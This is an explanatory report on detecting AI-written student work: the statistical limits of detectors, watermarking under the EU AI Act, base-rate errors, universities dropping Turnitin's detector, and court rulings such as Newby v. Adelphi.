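Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that better language models will imitate people more closely, so TV will shrink and detection will get harder. Their evidence is thin. They measured TV exactly only for artificial sequences of tokens. For real text they used GPT-2, and had to sort its vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation feasible. In both cases, larger models came closer to the text they had learned from.

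But GPT-2 is a base model, and assistant training seems to make a chatbot's writing less like people's. The prediction may well hold for base models, whose text GPTZero and Pangram mostly label as human. It has not held so far for unaltered chatbot text, which the best detectors of 2026 detect almost every time.

### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can work even when the distance is small, if it has enough text. Suppose a habit of phrasing appears in 55% of a chatbot's sentences and 45% of a person's. For a single sentence, TV is 0.1, and a detector does little better than chance. With 100 independent sentences, a detector that counts the habit and uses a threshold of 50 wrongly flags the person's text about 16% of the time and misses the chatbot's about as often. With 400 sentences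 and a threshold of 200, each error rate falls to about 2%.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this works for any distance above zero. If δ is the TV for one sample, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of A is on the order of

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − A))

so halving the distance roughly quadruples the amount of text required.

They also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. The AUROC of OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifiers rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the texts got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same source. That gain seems too large. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent text would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

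The theorem is hard to apply to a single essay, which may have only 25 sentences, all on one subject and each written to follow the last. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second version for dependent sentences, but it requires more text as the dependence gets stronger. Sadasivan and colleagues object that a university can hardly ask a student to write several essays for one assignment.

A whole degree's coursework would supply more text, but it may not all come from the same source. Pooling 40 essays might show that a chatbot wrote most of them, but would probably not reveal that it wrote only one. If a detector misclassifies a student's usual style as a chatbot's, pooling 40 honest essays in that style will compound the error and raise its estimate of the probability that the student cheated.

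### Many students instead of one human source

Both papers treat human writing as a single source with a known distribution. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (March 2026) pointed out that a university has thousands of students who each write differently, and that the person checking an essay usually doesn't know how its author normally writes. Statisticians call "the student wrote it" a composite null hypothesis because it covers many possible sources of text.

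Garland's first bound comes from applying the earlier inequality to one student at a time. Let β be the detection rate, and let α be the FPR for a particular student, meaning the chance that the detector flags an essay that the student wrote alone. If the student's writing is within a distance δ of AI text, then

β − α ≤ δ, and so α ≥ β − δ

Now suppose that a share π of all students write this close to AI text. The FPR for everyone else can't be below zero, so the average over all students must satisfy

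average FPR ≥ π × (β − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of AI text, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The average false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%. If 10,000 students each submitted one honest essay, the detector would wrongly flag at least about 750. Most of these essays would come from the 1,000 students who write similarly to AI, each of whom would have at least a 75% chance of being wrongly flagged.

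The second bound covers a university that wants to protect every student. If no student's FPR may exceed α₀, then

β ≤ α₀ + δ*

where δ* is the distance between AI text and the student who writes most like it. With a limit of 1% and a closest student at 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. One such student is enough to impose this limit on the whole university.

The third bound concerns groups, such as students on one course or with the same first language:

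average FPR for the group ≥ β − TV(group's pooled writing, AI text)

If the distance between a group's pooled writing and AI text were 0.6, a detector that caught 80% of AI text would wrongly flag at least 20% of the group's essays.

The group bound seems the most realistic of the three. One student's writing is within 0.05 of AI text only if even a detector built for that student alone, with perfect knowledge of how they write, would do barely better than chance. Few people can write long essays that much like a chatbot's. A group's pooled writing can be closer to AI text than its members' writing is on average, because it covers a much wider range of wordings.

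Garland acknowledges that the numbers in the 7.5% example are illustrative. Garland chose them to produce error rates similar to those in earlier studies, so the example isn't further evidence that error rates are that high. Garland also argues that an overlap of 5% to 20% is plausible at diverse universities, partly because detectors in the 2023 Stanford test flagged 61.3% of essays by second-language writers. But a poor detector can flag honest essays even without overlap, and GPTZero and Pangram have since classified all 91 of those essays as human-written.

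The case for very small individual distances is weaker still. Garland treats the distance between AI text and pooled human writing as an upper limit on the distance for individual students in the overlap. But the appendix to the same paper proves that the pooled distance can't exceed the average individual distance, which is close to the opposite.

### What the measurements imply

The cap can also be read backwards: subtracting a detector's FPR from its detection rate gives a minimum for TV. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught every plain AI passage and flagged none of the 495 human ones. Allowing for chance, suppose that the true detection rate is 99% and the true FPR is 0.6%. Then

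TV ≥ 0.99 − 0.006 = 0.984

At that distance the cap on AUROC is about 0.9999, so it places no practical limit on a detector.

Some of this distance could come from subject matter, since the chatbots chose their own topics. But Jabarian and Imas matched their AI texts to the human ones by topic, and Pangram's results in that test also imply a distance of at least about 0.98. At a length of a few hundred words, plain text from current chatbots is almost completely separable from human writing.

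The same figures limit how many writers can be in Garland's overlap. Rearranging the first bound, with δ still at 0.05, gives

π ≤ 0.006 ÷ (0.99 − 0.05) ≈ 0.6%

Counting the 99 authors instead of their 495 passages raises this limit to about 3%. Both figures are well below the 10% in Garland's example.

Those authors were established writers, though, and students' writing may be closer to AI text. Pangram wrongly labelled no more than 0.1% of the admissions essays from before ChatGPT "AI" in any year, which suggests that the overlap is small for at least some students. If Pangram would also have caught 90% of AI-written answers to the same questions, only about 0.1% of the applicants could have been within 0.05 of AI text. But the old essays can't show what share of AI-written answers Pangram would have caught, and applicants to a competitive master's programme are not typical students.

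Garland's title therefore overstates the results. The bounds show what must happen if enough students write like a chatbot, but only measurement can settle whether they do. Measuring this directly is difficult because, although a classifier that separates a group's essays from AI text shows that the distance between them is large, one that fails may simply be a bad classifier. Garland recommends the more practical test of running the detector on essays that students are known to have written themselves and reporting the FPR separately for each group and type of assignment.

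### Where the limits could matter

Student and AI writing are most likely to overlap heavily in short, tightly constrained answers. If 40% of students and 60% of a chatbot's answers use the same textbook definition word for word, the overlap is at least 0.4 and TV is at most 0.6. No detector with an FPR of 1% could then catch more than 61% of the AI answers. Proofs and beginners' code have the same problem. Garland also expects it in a 500-word summary of a set article, but less so when students write about their own experience. A detector that is good enough for one assignment could therefore be useless for another on the same course.

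Rewording could make the limits apply even to long essays, because the detector must then distinguish human writing from reworded AI text rather than from the AI's original output. Sadasivan and colleagues compare a program's paraphrases of a passage with the ways people would rephrase it. If the two are close, any detector must either miss many of the program's paraphrases or wrongly flag many of the people's.

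A low detection rate doesn't show that TV is small or that detectors have already reached this limit. Pangram and GPTZero missed nearly all the humanized abstracts in the Notre Dame test, but in one of those abstracts the average sentence had grown to 62 words, which a detector trained on that humanizer could probably have recognised. Pangram caught about 75% of Epoch AI's imitations of scientific writing with no false flags on the human science passages, which suggests a TV of roughly 0.75 or more. We can't tell from this test whether a better detector could catch nearly all of the imitations or whether the remaining quarter are beyond any detector's reach.

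### Watermarks

A company can avoid the problem by making its chatbot's text easier to identify. In a well-known design from 2023, the chatbot uses a secret key and the previous token to divide its vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before it chooses each token. It favours green tokens, and a checker with the key counts them.

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green for each token. A person who writes 300 tokens will use about 75 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.5. If 60% of the tokens in a chatbot's text of the same length are green, it will have 180, which is 14 standard deviations higher. The watermark raises TV almost to 1, even if the text reads exactly like a student's.

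If rewording removes half of the marks, about 42.5% of the tokens will be green. That is still 7 standard deviations above chance in a text of 300 tokens, but only 4 in a text of 100. Watermarks are therefore easiest to remove from short texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested this design on passages of about 300 tokens, with the FPR fixed at 1%. One round of paraphrasing lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to 80.7% with a paraphraser called DIPPER and to 54.6% with another. Five rounds with DIPPER lowered it to below 20%. Raters judged that about 70% of a sample of DIPPER's paraphrases preserved the content well, so a student who paraphrased repeatedly would risk changing the meaning. The test used small models and an early watermark, and its rates don't carry over to the systems companies use now.

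Those systems are new. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI output in a machine-readable form. For products already on the market before August 2026, the duty began on 2 December. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, reported that it would apply to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. It calls for a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Companies must also provide a way to check for the watermark, usually for free.

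By the end of July, the European Commission had counted about 190 signatories to the EU's transparency code for AI-generated content. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Coverage still varies by country. Anthropic began marking Claude's output worldwide in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*), while OpenAI plans to mark text and code generated in the EU (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*). ChatGPT's text may therefore be marked for a student in Paris but not for one in Chicago.

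A lecturer may also have to try each company's checker, since the code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to make their checkers work together. Even then, a negative result will prove little, because the student could have reworded the text or used a model without a watermark.

A positive watermark result is much stronger evidence than a detector score, but it shows only that a chatbot produced the wording. A student who writes a draft and has Claude polish it may also get marked text back. Watermarks can also be forged. Sadasivan and colleagues learned enough of the 2023 watermark's pattern to write text by hand that the checker classified as marked.

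### Providers' records

Retrieval, which searches a chatbot's past output for text matching the student's, works only if the company keeps records and lets universities search them. Unlike a detector score, a match would give the student and the lecturer a text to compare with the submitted work.

This method handles light rewording well because it searches for similar meaning instead of identical words. In Sadasivan and colleagues' test, it still found almost all of the AI passages after one paraphrase, though its accuracy fell below about 60% after five. Its serious weakness is that it can wrongly flag human writing. If someone asks a chatbot to paraphrase a student's own essay, the company's records will contain a close match for the original. The researchers were able to get human text flagged this way every time. They were considering a malicious accuser, but the same thing would happen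 to an honest student who asked a chatbot for a better version and then submitted the original. A saved draft dated before the chatbot's version might help the student.

Universities can't count on having such records to search. The EU code makes logging optional, and IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, notes that logging requires a registry database. The law firm PLMJ says logging suits text better than fingerprinting does, but isn't enough on its own to satisfy Article 50. Keeping everyone's conversations would also seriously invade their privacy.

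### A student's earlier writing

Comparing an essay with the same student's earlier work shows whether it fits how that student writes, rather than how students write in general. Garland recommends building profiles from several submissions for this reason, though universities still usually check a single text in isolation. Researchers in authorship verification, which tests whether a named person wrote a text, have long known that this is very hard without samples of that person's writing.

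A profile could protect a student whose plain, predictable prose resembles a chatbot's in some ways but is distinctive in others. It can't help a student whose writing is within 0.05 of AI text, because the first bound applies even to a detector with a perfect model of that student's writing. Profiles reduce the errors that come from pooling different students, which may well be most of the errors.

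A humanizer may remove a chatbot's habits without adding the student's, so the essay could pass an AI detector and still look unlike the student's other work. A chatbot that has samples of the student's writing to imitate is harder to catch, and Epoch AI's results on style imitation give some reason to worry about this. Comparing essays also requires earlier work that the student definitely wrote, ideally under supervision. Even then, a mismatch could mean that the student had improved, was writing in an unfamiliar genre, or had help from a friend.

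An instructor can also get new evidence by asking the student about the essay. Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by basing each question on the last answer. A student who can explain why they picked an example, or rework the argument under a new assumption, shows that they understand the argument. Nerves or weak spoken English can make a student's answers worse, and a good answer doesn't prove who wrote the sentences. But rewording the essay beforehand doesn't help a student answer, unless they learn the argument while doing it.

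## Washington State University's decision to cancel its detector

In February 2026, Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector but kept the company's plagiarism checker. In a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), vice provost Bill Davis gave three reasons: the number of false positives, the distress of wrongly accused students, and a detector report that only instructors could see. Davis also listed six other research universities that have banned the detector's use in integrity cases, including Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington.

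### The figures in the memo

In the autumn term of 2024, Washington State ran 148,547 assignments through Turnitin. Davis estimated that the detector had wrongly flagged almost 1,485 of them. Nobody had counted these false flags. The estimate comes from multiplying the number of assignments by an assumed false positive rate (FPR) of 1%:

148,547 × 0.01 ≈ 1,485

An FPR applies only to human-written text, so this calculation assumes that students wrote every assignment without AI. If a chatbot had written 15% of them, about 126,000 human-written assignments would remain, and the estimate would fall to about 1,263. The calculation also assumes that Turnitin scored every assignment, but Turnitin doesn't score texts under 300 words.

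The 1% rate is uncertain. Davis, citing a law library's guide, said Turnitin claims a rate of 1% to 2%, but the company says it aims for a rate below 1%. If Turnitin meets that aim at Washington State, 1,485 is an upper limit. A false positive rate of 0.1% would give about 149 false flags. The estimate is best read as a warning that even a low error rate produces many errors at this scale.

According to the memo, the university's hearing boards found students "not responsible" in 33% of cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 because the accuser had submitted a detector result with no other evidence. The university already barred instructors from relying on a detector alone, so the boards were applying that rule, not concluding that a third of the accused students were innocent. Some instructors kept bringing such cases despite the rule.

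Davis doesn't give the number of cases, and they may not be typical. According to Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors*, a board hears a case if the student appeals, and otherwise a conduct officer hears it. Students had good reason to appeal when a detector score was the only evidence against them, so such cases may be more common before the boards than among accusations in general.

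Some instructors objected to the decision. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the university's Faculty Senate forum, criticizes the change for coming mid-semester without warning. It also points out that the memo justified the cancellation largely by citing a misuse that the rules already prohibited. Some instructors had treated a flag only as a reason to look further, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier writing. The published reply attributes the timing to the subscription's renewal date and accepts that instructors should have had more notice.

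The memo's third reason is that students can't see the report. Access would let honest students raise a problem before handing in an essay, but Davis doesn't discuss the risk that dishonest students could keep rewording until the score fell.

### Why a 1% false positive rate doesn't mean 99% certainty

It is easy to assume that if a detector has an FPR of 1%, a flagged student has only a 1% chance of being innocent. But the FPR is the share of human-written essays that the detector flags. A hearing board needs to know the share of flagged essays that are human-written, which also depends on how many essays AI wrote and how many of those the detector catches. If s is the share of essays written by AI and d is the detection rate, then

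share of flags that are false = FPR × (1 − s) ÷ [FPR × (1 − s) + d × s]

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which a chatbot wrote 1,500 and students wrote 8,500. A detector with a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 1,275 AI essays and 85 human ones. Students would therefore have written 85 of the 1,360 flagged essays, or about 6%. The table shows how this share changes when AI use is rarer or when every student who uses AI also rewords the result, with the false positive rate kept at 1%.

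| Essays written by AI | Detection rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 1,275 | 85 | 6% |
| 3% | 85% | 255 | 97 | 28% |
| 15%, all reworded | 4% | 60 | 85 | 59% |
| 3%, all reworded | 4% | 12 | 97 | 89% |

All the inputs are illustrative. The 4% is roughly the share of humanized abstracts that GPTZero caught in the Notre Dame test. No university knows the figure for its own students.

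Rewording makes the remaining flags less trustworthy because it removes correct flags and leaves the false ones. In the third row, the detector flags the same 85 honest students as in the first, but they are now the majority of those flagged. The assumption that every AI user rewords is extreme. If only half did, about 11% of flags would be false. A detector with an FPR of 0.1% would also reduce the share of false flags in the third row from 59% to about 12%.

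Washington State's hearing boards decide whether a violation is more likely than not. A flag alone would seem to meet that standard in the first row, where 94% of flagged essays are AI-written, but not in the third, where only 41% are. The board sees the same score in both cases and can't tell which row describes the course.

Mount Royal University's *Advisory* on AI detection makes the same point with figures from a 2026 paper by Bassett and colleagues. With an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, the chance that a flagged paper is AI-written ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on how many students use AI. By the formula above, the chance is below 50% only if AI wrote fewer than about 1.1% of the papers, and above 95% only if it wrote more than about 17%. A share below 1.1% is hard to believe for most courses now, so the low end of the range is unlikely for unaltered AI text.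 But effective rewording would reduce the detection rate below 90%, which could make low figures realistic again.

Even where 94% of flags are correct, a university that punished every flagged student would punish 85 honest ones for every 10,000 essays. Distinguishing them from the students who used AI requires other evidence, and Washington State tells instructors that its boards look for corroboration across several sources. An invented reference or a student's inability to explain the argument is stronger corroboration than an instructor's feeling that the essay sounds like a chatbot, because that feeling, like the detector's flag, is based on the wording.

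### Turnitin's count of AI-written essays

A university needs to know how common AI-written essays are to do this calculation itself. Two weeks after the Washington State memo, Turnitin (2026) published figures that appear to provide this. Between October 2025 and February 2026, an average of 14.8% of English-language submissions to its latest detector had 80% or more AI writing. The figure for its original detector was 3.3% between April and August 2023.

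Both figures come from the detector itself, so they measure how many essays it flagged at that level. They include false positives and leave out AI essays that it missed. If it caught 85% of AI essays at that level and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, a flagged share of 14.8% would imply that AI had written about 16% of the essays:

(0.148 − 0.01) ÷ (0.85 − 0.01) ≈ 0.16

If the detector caught only 50% of AI-written essays because many students reworded them, the same flagged share would imply that about 28% of essays were AI-written. The count therefore can't show how common AI writing is without separate evidence of the detector's accuracy, and using it to prove that most flags are correct would be circular.

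The rise since 2023 is also hard to interpret because Turnitin changed its detector during that time. Students almost certainly use AI more than they did in 2023, but a newer version may also catch more of it or wrongly flag more human writing. In *A brief update*, Anna Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin in California, reports a marked increase in flagged essays in autumn 2025. After meeting the students, Mills often concluded that the flag was wrong and apologised. Mills wondered whether an update meant to catch paraphrased text was responsible. One teacher's experience isn't enough to settle that, and some of the students may have misled Mills, but the increase came at about the start of the period covered by Turnitin's higher figure.

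### Other universities that dropped or kept detectors

Vanderbilt University made the same decision in August 2023, after several months of using Turnitin's detector and meeting the company. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), Vanderbilt objected that Turnitin had not explained how the detector reached its verdicts, and raised privacy concerns about sending student work to other companies' detectors. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), Vanderbilt had also estimated that a 1% error rate would have mislabelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers submitted in 2022. Davis later used the same calculation, which assumes that every paper was human-written.

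More universities followed. UCLA and UC San Diego dropped Turnitin's detector in 2024, and Curtin University in Australia did so in January 2026, according to Aformeziem. The University of Waterloo in Canada announced its decision in May 2025 and switched the detector off that September. The University of Cape Town ended its use of the score on 1 October 2025, partly to protect students' trust, according to Cape Times' *UCT discontinues AI detection tools including Turnitin’s AI score* (2025). Nova News' *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties* reports a similar decision at the University of the Free State, also in South Africa.

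Some of the evidence behind these decisions is old. University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* cites three papers as evidence that detectors are unreliable: the 2023 test of six kinds of rewording, the earlier test of 14 tools, and Sadasivan and colleagues' theoretical argument. Both tests included the 2023 version of Turnitin's detector, not the version Waterloo switched off two years later. Vanderbilt's objection that Turnitin had not explained its verdicts is less dated because it doesn't depend on the error rate.

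Many institutions have kept detection. Local News Matters found that California State University spent over $1.1 million on Turnitin in 2025, including $163,000 (about 15%) for the AI detector. According to WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026), Louisiana State University had a university-wide Turnitin licence in January 2026, when flagged students were waiting for misconduct hearings. Aformeziem says UK universities have not followed the universities that dropped detection.

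A college can leave Turnitin and still have access to AI detection. City Colleges of Chicago ended its Turnitin contract in September 2025 because it could not accept new terms on student data. Its announcement to staff, *Use of TurnItIn Ends Soon. New Platform Forthcoming*, said the replacement would be Copyleaks, which offers optional AI detection. Copyleaks flagged five of the ten human-written controls in the 2023 rewording test, although the current product may be much better.

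### The case for using a flag to start a conversation

Mills opposed detectors for two years, then began using Turnitin's in online writing courses. A first-year student had kept handing in work that was clearly not their own, along with a document history that showed them typing it. The student admitted using AI only after realising that the college would run the work through a detector if they appealed.

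Mills tells students in advance about the detector and its errors, and never treats a flag as proof. A flagged student may have to discuss the essay and how they wrote it before getting a grade. If they can discuss it, show some history of the work and deny using AI, Mills gives them the benefit of the doubt whatever the score. If they can't discuss it, they rewrite it. In an anonymous survey at the end of the autumn 2025 course, no student opposed detection, though Mills acknowledges that some may not have trusted the survey to be anonymous.

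The illustration gives this approach some support. If no one rewords, 94% of the flagged essays are AI-written, compared with 15% of all essays, so the flags are a good guide to which students to speak to first. Even if every AI user rewords, 41% of the flagged essays are AI-written. A mistaken conversation also harms a student far less than a mistaken punishment.

But once rewording is common, the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a student wrote the essay. In the same example, the detector clears 9,855 essays, of which 1,440 (14.6%) are AI-written, almost the same share as before the check. A lecturer who speaks only to flagged students will miss nearly everyone who used an effective rewriting tool.

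The conversations can also do harm. Mills found the meetings in autumn 2025 stressful, and students may feel accused even when the teacher is careful. The approach depends on the teacher being willing to believe the student over the software. The hearing-board figures suggest that some Washington State instructors were not willing, since they brought cases based only on a detector score.

Turnitin's position is close to Mills's. The company already warned against punishing students on the score alone, and it now presents detection as a first step before teaching responsible AI use. It also promotes Turnitin Clarity, which records how a student writes an assignment and includes an AI assistant that gives feedback but does not write the text. Turnitin describes this as a move from detection to transparency, but Clarity also checks for AI writing, and the company has a commercial interest in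 selling universities a new product as confidence in its detector falls.

### What the English regulator recommends

In November 2026, England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, advised universities to look beyond detection. It had studied AI in universities from June to September with Advance HE, a higher education charity, reviewing published work and talking with 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. Its report, *Making AI work for students* (2026), concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge or skills being tested. It adds that detectors do not identify AI use consistently and reliably, and that a university usually can't prove whether a student followed its AI policy.

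The research did not include a new test of detectors, and conversations can't show what share of assessments are vulnerable. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on any detector's error rate. A take-home essay that a chatbot can write well is weak evidence of what a student knows, even if nobody is ever accused. *The perfect storm*, another 2026 report on AI and assessment in British higher education, similarly argues that an assessment is harder to interpret as evidence when universities can't verify AI use.

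The regulator says that assessments designed to prevent AI use will often be the most effective. In a blog post, Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), from the two organisations, give exams, presentations, performances and practical tests as examples. They also describe the University of Bath's "two lane model", in which each assessment must either take place in a closed, AI-free setting or assume that students will use AI. Davis recommended a similar approach from the University of Sydney to Washington State instructors, and urged departments to plan across whole degrees instead of leaving each instructor to redesign a course alone.

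This removes the need to guess who wrote a text, because supervision prevents most AI use in the closed lane and AI use is allowed in the open lane. The difficulty is now in designing open assignments that still test something the student has learned.

### Objections to exams, vivas and writing records

Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) quotes a university provost who considers in-person exams a poor test of students' skills. A two-hour exam can check whether a student understands a subject, but not whether they can research and revise a long argument over several weeks.

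With oral assessment, universities risk rewarding students who already speak well instead of teaching the others to, as Wright and Ji (2026) warn in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*. Second-language speakers, whom detectors once flagged often, could also be at a disadvantage. A short conversation that tests only whether students understand their own essay is probably fairer than a graded performance.

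Universities can also ask for drafts and a record of how the work developed. Goldbach, whose company sells software for documenting the writing process, argues in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that a paraphrasing tool can't fake this history. The case of the student Mills described suggests that a history can be faked. That student's history showed the work being typed, but Mills suspected that they had either copied it out by hand or used a program that types automatically. A record of how a student's ideas changed is harder to fake than a record of keystrokes, but checking it requires someone to read it.

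The biggest obstacle to replacing detectors may be the staff time and money it would take. Aformeziem, who wants universities to stop relying on detectors, accepts that oral defences, staged submissions and in-person work all take more staff time per student than a take-home essay. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, agrees that relying on detection is a dead end, but says that universities have little money for change and need more help with how to carry it out. A five-minute conversation about each of the 148,547 assignments that Washington State checked in one term would take about 12,400 hours. Under a two-lane model, a university could limit those conversations to the assessments that most need to be secure.

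## Newby v. Adelphi University: a detector score as evidence

On 28 January 2026, a New York judge annulled Adelphi University's finding that a first-year student had used AI to write an essay, which Turnitin had scored as 100% AI-generated. The judge faulted how Adelphi handled the case but did not rule on whether detectors are accurate (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber, 2026).

### The essay and the accusation

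Orion Newby, who has been diagnosed with level 2 autism, enrolled at Adelphi in August 2024 through Bridges, its support programme for autistic students and others. That November he submitted an essay for a World Civilization course, after getting help from a Bridges tutor. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero, met Newby on 20 November and filed a misconduct report the same day. According to Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, the university considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby said that his disabilities and the tutoring had shaped its style.

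Oelze suspected that Newby had used Grammarly, a program that corrects writing and can also generate it. Newby denied using it to write the essay, but Oelze reported that he had admitted using it. Both accounts can be true if Newby used Grammarly only for corrections. The court did not have to decide what the program had changed. If it reworded whole sentences, Turnitin may have correctly detected AI wording in an essay whose content was Newby's own.

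His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and one from Grammarly, the company whose software he had allegedly used to cheat. Both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

On 3 December Michael Lacombe, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, notified Newby that he was responsible and had 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby asked to appeal, but Lacombe refused on 7 December, writing that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence sufficient. A second offence could have meant expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. Newby sued in July 2025.

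### The four grounds for annulment

New York courts give private universities broad discretion over discipline, but a judge can annul a decision if it has no rational basis or if the university did not substantially follow its own rules. Marber found against Adelphi on both grounds.

On 4 December, Professor Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. He advised Newby to reply denying that he had written the essay with AI. Marber held that this email at least weakened the accusation on which everything else rested, and that Adelphi's decisions therefore had no valid basis.

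This is the most debatable of the grounds, because Oelze did not clearly withdraw the accusation and may only have been explaining how to contest it. But the email showed that Oelze and Lacombe each treated the other as the person who had decided. Oelze thought Lacombe's office would weigh the evidence, while Lacombe notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible.

Adelphi also denied Newby an adviser, although its Code of Conduct lets students bring an adviser of their choice to all disciplinary meetings and hearings. Adelphi argued that only its separate Code of Academic Integrity applied, but Marber found nothing in the Code of Conduct that exempted plagiarism cases.

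Marber held that Lacombe had failed even to consider the two detector results in Newby's favour. The Code of Conduct provides for a meaningful opportunity to be heard and requires findings to rest on a preponderance of the relevant information, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not.

Finally, Lacombe both issued the decision and ruled on the appeal against it, which in Marber's view made the right to appeal in Adelphi's own code meaningless. The law firm LCW advises in *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* that someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

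Marber annulled both decisions, cancelled the workshop and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Newby had also asked for his tuition and fees back but did not get them.

Marber made no finding that Newby did not use AI, although CBS News reported otherwise. The judge also did not decide whether Turnitin's score was right or forbid Adelphi to use detectors. Adelphi could in principle still have found Newby responsible if it had given him an adviser, weighed all three results and sent the appeal to someone else. The ruling also has limited reach, because New York's Supreme Court is a trial court despite its name, and the decision depends heavily on Adelphi's own codes.

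### When detectors disagree

Adelphi had to consider the two favourable results, but they didn't necessarily deserve much weight. In the 2023 test of six kinds of rewording, ZeroGPT averaged only 31% accuracy on unaltered AI text. If a tool clears most texts, whether a person or an AI wrote them, a favourable result is weak evidence that a student wrote the essay.

A panel can estimate how much a "human" verdict should change its mind. Suppose that, on the other evidence, it thinks there is an 80% chance that AI wrote an essay, which is odds of 4 to 1. It then multiplies those odds by the share of AI texts that the second detector clears, divided by the share of human texts that it clears:

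| Second detector | AI texts cleared | Human texts cleared | New odds | Chance that AI wrote the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 95% | 2.9 to 1 | 75% |
| Strong | 5% | 99.5% | 0.2 to 1 | 17% |
| Strong, but the student may have used a humanizer | 90% | 99.5% | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |

The figures are illustrative, and the calculation is valid only if the two detectors' errors are independent. If a good detector doesn't flag the work, that should count heavily in the student's favour, unless the panel has reason to suspect that AI text was reworded well enough to evade detection.

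Agreement between detectors can also mislead. In the 2023 Stanford test, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, with an average false positive rate of 61.3%, all seven would have flagged at most about three of the same essays (0.613⁷ ≈ 3%).

The same problem arises at low error rates. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of 10,000 honest essays and their errors are independent, both will flag about one essay. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's errors, both will flag 50. A university can't tell from the two published error rates which case applies. It would have to run both detectors on the same essays, all written before ChatGPT was released.

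With a dozen detectors to choose from, someone accusing or defending a student can keep trying until one gives the result they want. A university could prevent some of this by naming one detector and version in its rules before any dispute arises.

### Rulings for universities and cases still open

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, lost a more serious case against the University of Minnesota, which expelled him over alleged AI use on an exam that banned it. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the state's Court of Appeals affirmed the expulsion in February 2026. Yang had objected to the hearing panel admitting an AI-probability score, among other evidence, but the panel did not rely on detectors.

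| | Newby | Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Turnitin score of 100% | Graders' judgment, irrelevant sources, missing citations, inconsistent testimony |
| Chance to respond | Meeting with the professor, written objections | 35-page reply, then a hearing with witnesses |
| Support | No adviser of his choice | An advocate |
| Appeal within the university | Refused by the official who had issued the decision | Heard by a vice provost |
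| Penalty | Plagiarism workshop | Expulsion |
| Court | Annulled it | Upheld it |

Yang's graders had also compared his answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and some exact matches, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). Such matches are stronger evidence than a score because the student can inspect them, but their weight still depends on how often unsuspected students' answers would also match ChatGPT's. At the hearing, Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers to challenge the comparison, but the chair stopped the attempt, saying that the panel did not create new evidence.

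Yang also sued university officials in federal court, which dismissed the case in October 2025. LCW says the dismissal was without prejudice, which would let Yang file again. Mealey's reports in *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student’s AI Cheating Case* (2025) that the judge dismissed one constitutional claim with prejudice. The two sources may be describing different claims. The judge found that Yang had received notice, representation and an appeal, and said courts should overrule academic discipline only in extreme cases.

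A Dubai court also sided with a university, upholding a student's dismissal over a master's thesis. The court cited fabricated references as well as AI use, according to Ali, in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*. A panel can check without a detector whether a reference exists.

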